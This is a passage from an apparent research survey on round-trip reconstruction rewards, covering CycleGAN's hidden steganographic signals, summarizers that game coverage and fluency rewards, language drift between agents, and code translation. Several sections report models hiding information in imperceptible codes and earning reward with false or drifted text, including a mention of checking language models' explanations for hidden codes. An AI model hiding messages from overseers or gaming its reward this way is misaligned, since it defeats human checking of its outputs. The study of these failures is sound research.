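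In a Russian example, the English source says of a canyon, "It's not the beach, but it's not a forest either". The untrained model left this sentence out. The trained model restored it but dropped the second "not", writing *Eto ne plyazh, no eto tozhe les* ("It's not a beach, but it's also a forest"). The error is visible in the returned English, so it does lower the reward. But a missing three-letter word removes few of the character sequences that chrF++ counts, so the reward loses far less from the missing "not" than it gains from the restored sentence.

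Attia and Fikri also compared chrF++ and BLEU as rewards across six combinations of model and language. Forward chrF++ rose by an average of 2.5 points with chrF++ as the reward and 1.6 with BLEU. BLEU gives no credit for a nearly correct word, so it distinguishes less well among a weak model's poor early outputs.

They then trained the 600-million-parameter model on Central Aymara using a reward from BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a sentence. The model quickly learned to produce English that scored well on BLEURT while its translations into Aymara collapsed. This happened even though BLEURT responds to meaning as well as to matching words, which might seem to make it better suited to scoring paraphrases.

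## Image translation: hidden signals and their repair, 2017 to 2024

Researchers found that CycleGAN, trained on unmatched collections of aerial photographs and street maps, encoded the fine detail of a whole photograph inside an ordinary-looking street map. In language translation, errors that survive a round trip usually affect only a word or two.

### How CycleGAN works

CycleGAN trains four networks together. The generator f turns a photograph into a map, and the generator g turns a map into a photograph. Two discriminators, one for photographs and one for maps, learn to tell real pictures from generated ones.

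1. f draws a map from a photograph x, and g rebuilds the photograph from that map.
2. g draws a photograph from an unrelated map y, and f rebuilds the map from that photograph.
3. The discriminators score how real the generated map and photograph look.
4. The cycle loss measures how far the two rebuilt pictures are from the originals, pixel by pixel.
5. f and g change so as to lower the cycle loss and to get better scores from the discriminators.
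6. The discriminators train on a mix of real and generated pictures.

The generators minimize

realism loss of f + realism loss of g + 10 × (average |g(f(x)) − x| + average |f(g(y)) − y|).

Every step from x to g(f(x)) is differentiable, so backpropagation can calculate how a small change to any pixel of the map would alter the rebuilt photograph. This gradient trains f directly, without the sampling that captions require.

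*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* tested realism by showing people a real picture next to a generated one. People took CycleGAN's map for the real one in 23 percent of trials, compared with less than 3 percent for rival methods that also trained on unpaired images. The paper also tested each loss alone on street photographs, where the task was to label every pixel as road, car, building or another category. With only the cycle loss, the network labeled 10 percent of pixels correctly. With only the realism loss, it reached 53 percent by producing the same label map for every photograph. With both, it reached 58 percent but sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, an error that neither loss rules out.

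The paper reported that rebuilt pictures were very close to the originals, even for maps and aerial photographs, but did not explain how. A low cycle loss should be impossible for maps and photographs. Two photographs of the same street, one with a parked red car and one without, have the same correct map. Given that map, g can return only one photograph, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two. The same applies to roof colors, shadows and the positions of trees. If g used only what a map normally shows, it would fill in typical roofs and trees, and the rebuilt photograph would differ from the original in many small ways.

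### The signal in the map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it photographs it had not seen. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid gray, but the photograph rebuilt from that map had every dot in place. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of pictures.

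Several tests located the missing information. When Chu and colleagues strongly increased the local contrast of a generated map, a fine texture appeared in areas that had looked blank, while a real map treated the same way stayed much plainer.

Next they added random noise to generated maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, did almost as much damage as stronger noise. Noise that varied smoothly across neighboring pixels did little damage. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint pattern that changed from pixel to pixel, not in the visible map.

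They also edited the signal. They pasted a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, ran f again, and recorded how the generated map changed, then repeated this with a tree in a different spot. When they added both changes to the original map, g produced a photograph with both trees. The change for one tree spread far beyond the tree's location, but g still produced the tree when they erased the distant part. Adding the same change to a map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree. The code therefore has some structure, but it depends on the rest of the picture.

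In the last experiment, Chu and colleagues kept g fixed, picked a target photograph x*, and used gradient descent to search for a map y that minimized

‖g(y) − x*‖.

Starting from almost any map, Chu and colleagues found a version that looked identical but made g, the network that turns maps back into photographs, produce the target photograph. Researchers construct adversarial examples the same way, making tiny changes to an input so that a network gives the output an attacker chose. The cycle loss, ‖g(f(x)) − x‖, has the same form as the objective for crafting these maps, except that a network f produces the map. Chu and colleagues therefore interpret CycleGAN's training as training a generator of adversarial examples. Crafting a map also took smaller changes as training went on, which indicates that g was becoming sensitive to fainter signals.

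This code arose during training without anyone designing it, because small adjustments to the map's pixels were an effective way for gradient descent to lower the loss. A map of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 color values. If each value can stay the same or move one level up or down without anyone noticing, the map can carry 196,608 × log₂3, or about 312,000 bits. This is 39 kilobytes, more than a JPEG of a photograph that size usually needs. The discriminator was supposed to reject unrealistic maps, but a signal this faint makes the map only slightly less realistic.

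Freezing the reconstructor would not by itself prevent hidden signals, since Chu and colleagues found their crafted maps with the reconstructor fixed. But it would stop the reconstructor from becoming easier to steer. In the first version of their paper, Chu and colleagues called the objective "in some sense too easy". In the final version, they propose giving the map a fourth color channel to hold the extra information openly, so that the visible channels would not have to carry it.

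### Adding noise

The hidden signal can let errors in the visible output go uncorrected. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) describes a CycleGAN that turned frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto into label maps, in which each color stands for a class of object. One label map shows a car as part building and part tree. The rebuilt frame still shows the car perfectly, so the cycle loss barely penalized the wrong labels.

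They tried two repairs. One adds random noise to the label map before g sees it, with a standard deviation of roughly 8 brightness levels out of 256. Faint signals no longer get through, so f is no longer rewarded for producing them. The other adds a "guess discriminator", which receives an original picture and its reconstruction in random order and is trained to pick out the reconstruction, while the generators are trained to make it fail.

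To measure the effect, Bashkirova and colleagues changed every pixel of the generated map to the nearest color in the official palette, which removes faint variations but keeps the labels. They then rebuilt the picture from both versions of the map. Their "reconstruction honesty" score is the error with the cleaned map minus the error with the original one, so a score near zero means that g used only the labels. The table also gives label accuracy, averaged over classes. UNIT and MUNIT are two other systems that learn without matched pairs, while pix2pix learns from them.

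| System | Honesty score, game frames | Honesty score, aerial photos | Label accuracy, game frames | Label accuracy, aerial photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| CycleGAN with noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| UNIT | 6.4 | 19.6 | 7.5% | 21.2% |
| MUNIT | 2.5 | 21.4 | 12.6% | 15.3% |
| pix2pix | – | – | 40.4% | 30.1% |

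The repairs cut the honesty score, where lower is better, by 44 to 67 percent but raised accuracy by only about one point, so most of the labeling errors must have had causes other than hidden signals. MUNIT has the best honesty score on game frames but labels them much less accurately than CycleGAN does, so a good honesty score does not indicate a correct translation.

Improvements are also harder to attribute to the guess discriminator than the table suggests, because Bashkirova and colleagues lowered the weight of the cycle loss from 10 to between 1 and 2 when they used it. A weaker cycle loss reduces the training pressure on f to hide information. The test of the noise repair on aerial photographs used the original weights, so its improvement from 21.8 to 12.3 is a fair comparison.

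In another test, CycleGAN turned pictures of one animated actor into pictures of another in the same pose, which loses almost no information, so the task did not require a hidden signal. The reconstructions were still about six times as sensitive to noise as those of a CycleGAN trained with noise. Training with noise also lowered the error of the translated pictures by about a third. These results suggest that a hidden code can be easier to learn than the intended mapping, even when the model could reconstruct the picture without one.

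The honesty score can miss wrong labels. The guess-discriminator version had never seen a green and white truck in training. It labeled the green part as vegetation and the white part as building, and g turned these labels back into a rough picture of the truck. The labels' colors are all in the official palette, so cleaning up the colors doesn't change the labels, and the score doesn't count them as dishonest.

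Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, compared random noise with rounding. Their network also labeled street photographs, but it learned from correct labels as well as from the round trip. It gave each pixel a score for each of 20 classes, and g rebuilt the photograph from these scores. They measured labeling quality by the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over classes.

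The network scored 40.2 percent without the round trip and 39.4 percent with it. Adding random noise at nine strengths gave results from 38.7 to 42.1 percent, with no clear trend. Rounding every class score to one of four levels (2 bits) gave the best result, 45.1 percent, and hardly changed reconstruction quality (25.30 decibels, compared with 25.37).

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt attribute the gain to a bottleneck that keeps hidden information out. But 20 scores of 2 bits each give 40 bits per pixel, and an ordinary color pixel takes only 24, so the rounded scores could still encode the whole photograph. When the researchers rounded each score to a single bit, labeling quality collapsed to 7.7 percent, while reconstruction quality fell only to 24.38 decibels. Unstable training may explain the collapse, but the result shows that a network can rebuild a picture well from coarse, discrete scores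 that make very poor labels.

### Denoising and filtering

Adding noise slightly damages the whole picture, whereas a denoiser is meant to remove only the hidden signal. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) placed a denoising network between the two generators, so that g receives a cleaned copy of f's picture. They wanted to turn daytime driving scenes into night scenes that could be used to train other networks. Their system's pictures worked better for this purpose than those from a plain CycleGAN, MUNIT or the similar DRIT.

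*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) compared the denoiser with two other repairs on microscope images. Its CycleGAN starts from a mask, a drawing that marks where each cell nucleus should be, and generates a realistic image to match. In one severe case, the image showed only one nucleus, but the other generator rebuilt almost the entire mask from that image. The discriminator did not prevent this, because an image with few nuclei looks as real as one with many.

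Their own repair is a filter that removes the upper half of the image's spatial frequencies, much as JPEG compression does. Like the denoiser, which is frozen during training, the filter acts only on the copy that goes to the reconstructor. The discriminator still receives the unfiltered image.

Utz and colleagues tested the repairs by training a nucleus-finding network entirely on generated images, each paired with its rebuilt mask, and running it on real ones. On the more varied of two datasets, under a strict matching standard, the network's F1 score (a combined measure of missed nuclei and false ones) was 43 percent with plain CycleGAN, 62 percent with the denoiser and 67 percent with the filter. Random noise averaged 44.5 percent, but its three runs varied so widely that the average is unreliable. Under a looser standard, the denoiser and the filter scored about the same.

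The denoiser left some of the code intact, so a few nuclei still appeared in the rebuilt mask but not in the image. With the filter, Utz and colleagues saw no such cases, but the generated images still did not match the original masks. The filter made the rebuilt mask agree with the image, so missing nuclei now showed up as reconstruction errors. Utz and colleagues could use the rebuilt masks instead of the originals, but this would not work for someone who needed the image to follow the original mask.

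The filter takes little computation, but it also removes real detail, such as small bright spots inside nuclei. This detail is hardly needed to rebuild a mask. In a task where fine texture is part of the content, the filter would remove that texture before the image reached the reconstructor, so the reconstruction objective would no longer train f to get it right.

### StegoGAN

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes use of the hidden signal. Street maps contain place names that aerial photographs lack. A generator that turns photographs into maps is trained against a discriminator that has learned from real maps with names, so it adds made-up names. When CycleGAN turns a map into a photograph and back, the correct names return because the generated photograph carries them in a faint signal. The hidden signal is therefore needed for content that has no counterpart in the other kind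 of picture.

StegoGAN gives this content a separate route, much like the extra channel that Chu and colleagues proposed. When StegoGAN turns a map into a photograph, a small network scores each internal feature from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to lack a counterpart. Features with high scores stay out of the photograph and go straight to the network that rebuilds the map. Added noise keeps them from also passing through the photograph, and a penalty on high scores keeps the separate route from carrying everything.

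While learning to turn photographs into maps, StegoGAN also receives features separated from a real map. These let it draw place names that pass the discriminator without learning to invent them. After training, it receives only a photograph and leaves the names out.

Wu and colleagues tested StegoGAN on three tasks where one side of the training data contained something the other lacked. In the first, up to 65 percent of the maps had highways but none of the photographs did. StegoGAN drew no false highways at any proportion, while every other method drew more as the proportion rose. In the second, which used French maps with place names, 75 percent of StegoGAN's pixels were close to the correct color, compared with 58 percent of CycleGAN's. The third task was to convert one type of brain scan into another, with tumors only in the second type. A tumor detector flagged 21.9 of every 10,000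 pixels in CycleGAN's scans of healthy brains, and 1.1 in StegoGAN's.

All the brains in that test were healthy, so a system that never draws tumors would get a perfect score. The test cannot show what StegoGAN would do with a scan that contains a tumor. StegoGAN could erase the tumor if it treated it as content without a counterpart.

The method also depends on the penalty setting. The supplement to *StegoGAN* (2024) reports false highway rates of 0 percent at a setting of 0.3, 1.1 percent at 0.5 and 16.8 percent at 0.6. At 0.1, the maps lost much of their detail. Someone has to choose the setting, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which features lack a counterpart is partly subjective. In the version they used for French maps, the regions the network set aside overlapped the actual place names by only 25 percent, because they also included features such as rivers and highways.

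### From pixels to words

The incentive to hide a signal applies equally to text. A reconstruction reward increases with every detail the reconstructor recovers, including details the output should leave out. A good summary omits most of an article, as a good map omits the cars, but in both cases the model gets a higher reward if its output retains that information.

Signals are harder to hide in text than in images, because a word can't be changed imperceptibly the way a pixel's brightness can. CycleGAN's gradients also specify how to change every pixel, whereas a policy that learns by sampling must first produce a useful code by chance. Few accidental codes will work on a frozen reconstructor, but one trained alongside the policy can learn to decode them. Some training methods pass approximate gradients through discrete choices, as Löhdefink and Fingscheidt did by treating rounded scores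 as unrounded when they computed the gradients. A text system trained this way would lose some of the protection that sampling gives.

Text still leaves some room for a hidden code. A caption with 20 places where either of two synonyms would do can carry 20 bits, enough to tell about a million photographs apart. Listing five objects in a chosen order adds almost 7 bits, since there are 120 possible orders. Choosing which details to mention adds more. This is far less than the 312,000 bits in a map, so a caption could hide a label that a reconstructor has learned to recognize, but not a whole photograph.

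Chu and colleagues' noise test can be adapted to text by rewording the output without changing its meaning and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse. Rewording would destroy a code based on synonyms or word order. In 2026, researchers also tested written explanations of language models' internal states for hidden codes. Rewording doesn't remove false statements that help the reconstructor, because a faithful paraphrase preserves them. The text equivalent of the mislabeled truck would be a caption that describes a green and white truck as a hedge beside a white wall. Any paraphrase would still mention the hedge and the wall, so a reconstructor that had learned to turn them into a truck would still earn the reward.

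## Summaries and language drift, 2016 to 2026

In a text autoencoder, the policy, here called the compressor, reduces a sentence or an article to a few words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the original from them. If those words are ordinary language, they may work as a summary, and training doesn't require summaries written by people. Researchers have added other terms to the reward to keep the language ordinary.

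### Autoencoders that write sentences

Miao and Blunsom (2016), in *Language as a Latent Variable*, trained a compressor to shorten single news sentences. Their objective was to maximize

average log p(s|c) − λ · KL(q(c|s)‖p(c)),

where s is the sentence, c is the compressed version, q is the compressor, and p(c) is a language model trained on news sentences. The first term is the likelihood reward, whose average sets a lower bound on mutual information. The second is a KL penalty, but its reference model has not seen s. It therefore measures whether c is plausible as news text, not whether it is a plausible summary of this sentence.

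Language models give short texts higher probabilities, so the full penalty favored very short summaries. The reconstructor predicts each word partly from the words before it. With so little information in the summary, it would learn to rely on those words and ignore the summary. Miao and Blunsom therefore reduced the penalty's weight, λ, from 1 to 0.1.

An untrained compressor also chooses from tens of thousands of words at every step, so it almost never produces a useful sentence. Miao and Blunsom restricted it to words from the original sentence and trained it partly on real summaries. Their data came from Gigaword, a collection of 3.8 million news articles, with each article's first sentence as the input and its headline as the summary. With 500,000 labeled pairs, adding the autoencoder raised ROUGE-1 from 29.1 to 30.1. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a human one,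 on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-2 measures shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both.

Wang and Lee (2018), in *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a summarizer without labeled pairs. Like CycleGAN, their system has a discriminator, which learns to tell real headlines from the compressor's output. The headlines don't have to match the articles. The compressor is rewarded for output that the discriminator classifies as a real headline and for good reconstruction, which has a weight of 25. When this weight was too high, the output stopped resembling human sentences, and when it was too low, the output was sometimes unrelated to the article.

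Wang and Lee also found a hidden signal much like the one in CycleGAN's maps. At each step, the compressor assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. When the reconstructor received these probabilities instead of the chosen words, the compressor stored information about the article in them, and it became hard to draw meaningful sentences from them. They prevented this by giving the reconstructor only the chosen words.

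Baziotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *SEQ^3*, replaced the discriminator with a language model and passed approximate gradients through the choice of words. Their objective has four terms:

- reconstruction, with a weight of 1;
- topic, also with a weight of 1, which compares the average word embedding of the summary with that of the sentence, counting rare words in the sentence more;
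- a KL penalty toward a language model, with a weight of 0.1;
- a length penalty, with a weight of 0.1.

The table gives ROUGE scores on Gigaword, including those from tests in which Baziotis and colleagues removed a term.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight words of the sentence | 21.9 | 7.7 | 20.5 |
| Wang and Lee, before round-trip training | 21.3 | 5.6 | 18.9 |
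| Wang and Lee, after | 28.1 | 10.0 | 25.4 |
| SEQ^3 | 25.4 | 8.2 | 22.7 |
| SEQ^3 without the language model | 24.5 | 6.7 | 21.8 |
| SEQ^3 without the topic term | 3.9 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Miao and Blunsom, 500,000 labeled pairs | 30.1 | 12.1 | 28.0 |
| Wang and Lee's compressor, 3.8 million labeled pairs | 33.2 | 14.2 | 30.5 |

Removing the language model lowered ROUGE-2 proportionally more than ROUGE-1, which suggests that the system still chose many of the right words but combined them less well. Removing the topic term made training fail altogether. Reconstruction and fluency were not enough for this system to start learning without a more direct signal that the summary should match the sentence's topic.

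Wang and Lee's higher scores are not strictly comparable, because their discriminator had seen the headlines of the articles used for training. Baziotis and colleagues count this as weak supervision.

SEQ^3 tends to copy the opening of the sentence. Baziotis and colleagues suspect this is because the reconstructor writes from left to right, so an early mistake leads to more mistakes. The compressor can prevent many of these by getting the first few words right. For an article headlined "forest manager bassett quits", most of SEQ^3's summary was "dave bassett resigned as manager of struggling english premier league side", and it ended with "forest on knocked round". News sentences usually start with the main point, so copying the opening can still earn a fair ROUGE score.

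### Filling in the blanks

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, asked the reconstructor to restore only the important words. Training works as follows.

1. A program picks the 15 words that are most characteristic of an article, meaning frequent in it but rare in other articles, and blanks out every occurrence.
2. The policy writes a summary within a word limit.
3. A frozen coverage model reads the summary and the blanked article, and guesses the missing words.
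4. The coverage score is the share of blanks it fills correctly, minus the share it fills correctly without a summary.
5. A frozen language model scores the summary's fluency.
6. The policy learns from a reward of 5 × coverage + fluency.

The subtraction in step 4 matters because the coverage model can fill a third of the blanks from the rest of the article alone. With human summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, it fills 73 percent, so their coverage score is 0.39.

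Laban and colleagues froze both scoring models because models that train together could "coordinate and cheat". The policy still learned shortcuts. In one case, every summary took the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filled in with names and keywords from the article. This earned a small coverage reward, but the statements were often false. Laban and colleagues added a rule that penalizes a summary if any word appears in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries. Two other rules penalize repeated three-word sequences and unfinished sentences.

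Each penalty is 2 points, slightly more than the average human-written summary scores for coverage (5 × 0.392 = 1.96). Each problem affected at most 5 percent of the final models' summaries. The reward needed no human labels, but people had to read the output to find these problems and write the rules.

On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the system reached a ROUGE-1 score of 37.7, compared with 35.5 for Wang and Lee's and 39.5 for a standard supervised model. Using the first three sentences of each article as the summary scored 40.3.

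The system's summaries scored higher than the human ones on both parts of the reward (0.404 against 0.392 for coverage and 0.627 against 0.612 for fluency), even though they were shorter. However, when the first author checked 200 of them without knowing which system had written them, 24 percent contradicted the article and 18 percent contained an ungrammatical sentence. For the supervised model, the figures were 11 and 7 percent.

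One article reported that religious weddings had fallen out of favor in Britain, but its summary said couples were opting for religious ceremonies. If "religious" was one of the blanks, the false summary would help fill it as well as a true one.

### Why a good code can be a poor summary

Without a length limit, the summary that best supports reconstruction is a copy of the whole article. Keeping it short requires a separate constraint, such as a word limit or a length penalty. Under such a constraint, the reward favors the details that are hardest to guess, like the batch number on a drug label, and a human summarizer would leave out many of them.

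Komatsuzaki (2018), in *Extractive Summary as Discrete Latent Variables*, compared ways of compressing a text so that a neural network could restore it. The two methods that tied for best both produce lists of keywords. One keeps the words most characteristic of the text, by the same kind of measure that Laban and colleagues used for their blanks. The other keeps the words that are hardest for a language model to predict.

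The following passage is invented, as are the ten-word summaries in the table.

*The council in Marfield voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool, which loses £40,000 a year. Councillor Edith Vance asked for a six-month delay so that swimmers could raise money, but lost the vote 7 to 4. The pool, built in 1934, will shut on 30 June.*

| Type | Summary |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | Marfield council will close its loss-making swimming pool in June |
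| Keyword list | Marfield pool £40,000 Vance six-month swimmers 7–4 1934 30 June |
| String of names | Marfield council Tuesday Councillor Edith Vance swimming pool swimmers June |
| Copied opening | The council in Marfield voted on Tuesday to close the |
| Filled-in frame | Edith Vance talks with Marfield council about the swimming pool |

The keyword list contains nearly every name and number, so the reconstructor mostly has to guess common words. But a reader can't tell from the list whether the pool will close. Replacing "1934" with "closing" would fix that but lower the reward, because the year gives the reconstructor more information. If the pool is equally likely to date from any of 100 years, the year provides log₂100, or about 6.6 bits, while the council's decision to close the pool or keep it open provides at most about 1 bit.

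A fluency score would penalize the keyword list and the string of names, but it would barely penalize the filled-in frame, which is good English, or the copied opening, which is fluent until it breaks off.

### English between French and German

The closest studies of how much a fluency score in the reward can repair are experiments on language drift. Language drift is the gradual loss of ordinary grammar or meaning in text that models exchange to earn a reward.

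In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two translation models, one that translates French into English and one that translates that English into German. The reward for the first model is the log probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence. The second model trains at the same time, learning to produce the correct German from whatever English it receives. As in a round trip, this reward depends only on how well the second model can translate the intermediate text, although here the text ends in German instead of returning to French.

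Both models first learned from translated TED talks. Lee and colleagues then trained them together on photo captions in French and German, and used the English captions only to measure drift. The first model was not rewarded for ending its sentences and kept repeating words, so the researchers capped the English at the length of the French. The table gives BLEU scores for both languages. The fluency score here comes from a language model trained on captions.

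| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained, German reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With image score | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With fluency score | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| With both scores | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Most of the gain in German came from the second model adapting to captions. Letting the English change as well raised the German score by only 2 points and lowered the English score by 15. Adding the fluency score recovered most of the loss in English and improved the German further, so the drifted English was not the best code for the task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added scores help by narrowing the range of messages the models have to search.

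Without these scores, "an old man wearing a black jacket" became "a old teaching black", followed by a string of repeated words. The German output still described an older man, but in a black shirt instead of a jacket. In one run, the models began to use "punk" for "child". The training data didn't link the two words, but "punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 test captions whose English reference contained "child", and the second model could translate it as *Kind*.

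The fluency score mainly repaired grammar. Lee and colleagues counted how often the model produced each word of the reference translation. The fluency score raised the rate from 57 to 72 percent for words such as "the" and "a", but made almost no difference for nouns and verbs. For adjectives, the rate fell from 32 to 21 percent. In one example, the translation no longer described a man's jacket as black. Unusual word substitutions became less common but did not disappear.

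The image score comes from a separate model that measures how well an English sentence matches the photo. Combined with the fluency score, it raised the rate for adjectives to 33 percent, for nouns from 39 to 43 percent, and for verbs from 18 to 26 percent. Lee and colleagues found no substitutions like "punk" in this version. On its own, the image score left the English almost as bad as before. Even with both scores, images added only 1 to 2 BLEU points, and that gain requires a photo for every sentence.

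### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to prevent drift without photos or a fluency score. They used the same translation task but replaced sampled rewards with approximate gradients. Their method repeats the following cycle.

1. Copy the current pair of models, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the German reward for 4,000 steps.
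3. Have the French-to-English teacher translate a set of French sentences.
4. Train the French-to-English student to imitate these translations for only 200 steps.
5. Train the English-to-German student for 300 steps to adjust to the new English.

The student imitates the teacher only briefly, so that it learns the teacher's regular habits but not its oddities. Languages lose irregular forms in a similar way when each generation learns from a limited number of examples. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

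Training on the German reward alone raised the German BLEU score from 15.7 to 27.1 and cut the English score from 29.4 to 14.5. With seeded iterated learning, German reached 28.3 and English stayed at 29.4. Lu and colleagues also compared seeded iterated learning with mixing in ordinary training on human translations. English fell to 19.2 when those translations had a low weight, and German reached only 24.6 when they had a high weight. A medium weight came close, with 27.4 for German and 29.7 for English.

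The system still made errors with rare words, and wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man in a harness climbing a rock wall. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycles and continued with the German reward alone, the English began to deteriorate immediately while the German kept improving. The method therefore limits drift but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

They also tested a KL penalty toward a language model trained on captions. It gave worse English and German than using no remedy. They attribute this to the part of the penalty that favors more random output. Like Miao and Blunsom's, this language model was not given the input.

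Lu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with a true round trip. One network described an object with five properties in five invented words, and another rebuilt the object from those words. Each property value had one correct word, so they could count errors exactly. After brief supervised training, the networks got about 65 percent of both words and properties right. Training them on reconstruction alone then improved both figures, but property accuracy ended up higher than word accuracy, so the second network must have rebuilt some properties from wrong words. As the relabeling argument predicts, a pair that started from random weights reconstructed new objects almost as well but used almost none of the correct words.

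In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), the same group identified weaknesses in both remedies. Mixing in human examples can lead to collapse late in training, while models trained with seeded iterated learning assign lower probabilities to human-written text. The follow-up combines the two methods.

### Three kinds of drift

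Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener picks the scene that the speaker means. Both earn a reward if the choice is right. They distinguish three kinds of drift:

- structural drift, where the text stops being grammatical, as in "it is camping camping";
- semantic drift, where words no longer fit the picture, as when a speaker wrote "tree" for the ground;
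- pragmatic drift, where the listener takes a message to mean something that a person would not.

To measure pragmatic drift, they compared how often the speaker's training partner, the listener, and people succeeded with the same messages. A speaker trained from scratch with its listener reached 98 percent with that listener and 50 percent with people, which is no better than guessing. An ordinary captioning model with no training on the game scored 77 percent with the listener and 78 percent with people. Fine-tuning such a model on the game's reward raised the listener's success to 82 percent but lowered people's to 62 percent. With a KL penalty, the listener's success rose to only 79 percent, but people's fell only to 69 percent.

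The best results came from freezing the captioning model and training only a second component, which chose among 20 of that model's captions. From the chosen captions, people picked the right scene up to 86 percent of the time.

Pragmatic drift can occur even when every message is fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues showed this by limiting the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene. When training changed only the component that chose among the captions, the listener succeeded 88 percent of the time and people succeeded 92 percent of the time. When training could also change the image-processing networks of both speaker and listener, the listener's success rate rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88 percent.

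In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, but the listener still picked the right one. The sentence had apparently gained an additional meaning for the two networks, perhaps the color of the hat or the brightness of the picture. Neither a fluency score nor a fact-checker could detect this, because the extra information was in which true sentence the speaker chose.

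Lazaridou and colleagues then trained speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. People's success rate rose for three of the four speakers tested, in one case from 81 to 86 percent. But the frozen listener reached 93 percent with that speaker, so its score still overstated how well people understood the messages.

### Summaries for other models, 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often compress text for a language model to read, because long inputs take a lot of compute. *SUMONE* (2026) uses a design close to the Summary Loop. It summarizes the older part of an AI agent's history, masks some of that history, and has a frozen model restore the masked parts from the summary and the context the agent keeps. GRPO trains the summarizer on the reconstruction score and a length penalty. The reward has no fluency term, so whether the summaries stay readable depends on the starting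 model and on what kind of text the frozen model can use.

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) also rewards a text summary for how accurately a second model makes predictions from it. The method includes a length term and a KL penalty toward the original model, which should help keep the summaries in ordinary language.

A summary that only a model will read does not have to be text. *Dynamic Long Context Reasoning over Compressed Memory via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compresses passages into numerical vectors and trains the compressor partly on how well a frozen language model can regenerate the passage from them. This avoids language drift, but people can't read the vectors to check what they contain.

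Rewards that resemble reconstruction provide more evidence about readability. *Cmprsr* (2025) first rewarded compressed text for helping a model answer questions about the original, but the compressor began listing many possible answers. The researchers then changed the reward to the probability that a model given the compressed text would produce the summary it had produced from the full text. The new reward also eases the conflict between recoverability and brevity, because the compressed text no longer has to preserve details that the summary leaves out.

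In *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025), a policy shortened job descriptions for a model that ranks search results. The summaries remained well formed, possibly because the ranking model had been trained on complete job descriptions. The policy also tended to write in English even when the job description was in another language. The ranking model had been trained on English descriptions, and the prompt was in English. Training a policy to write for a frozen model can thus keep the text readable while also introducing that model's biases.

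Pressure to be brief can change a model's style even without a reconstruction reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) trained language models to shorten their written reasoning. One model began to use fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd". It largely returned to normal sentences in a later phase that rewarded accuracy. When the compression phase went on too long, models skipped the reasoning and gave wrong answers.

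## Code: round trips checked by running programs, 2020 to 2026

Two programs can look different and still do the same thing. A computer can check this by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. So when a round trip starts from code, the rebuilt program only has to behave like the original, whereas a rebuilt sentence may lose points for a harmless paraphrase. The check is incomplete because no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Researchers usually rely on unit tests, which run a function on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones.

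### Translating between programming languages

Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues trained TransCoder, a model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python (*Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, 2020). They had no paired examples, so they used the method for unsupervised translation of natural language, which combines a shared representation, denoising and back-translation. Programming languages suit this method because they share many symbols, such as "if", "while", digits and the English words in comments.

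The validation and test sets contained 852 functions that a programming website had published in C++, Java and Python. A translation counted as correct if it gave the same outputs as the reference version. From C++ to Java, 60.9 percent of translations were correct, although only 3.1 percent matched the reference text exactly. BLEU scores were a poor guide to whether translations worked. Translations from C++ to Python scored 70.1 and 44.5 percent of them worked, while those from Java to Python scored 68.1 and only 35.0 percent worked. *The test set for the TransCoder system* (2020) points out that the test functions leave the model's accuracy on some program features unknown.

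The training, which used back-translation, never ran any code, and the model often generated a correct translation without ranking it first. When it generated 25 Python candidates for each Java function, at least one worked for 68.7 percent of the functions, about twice the rate for a single attempt.

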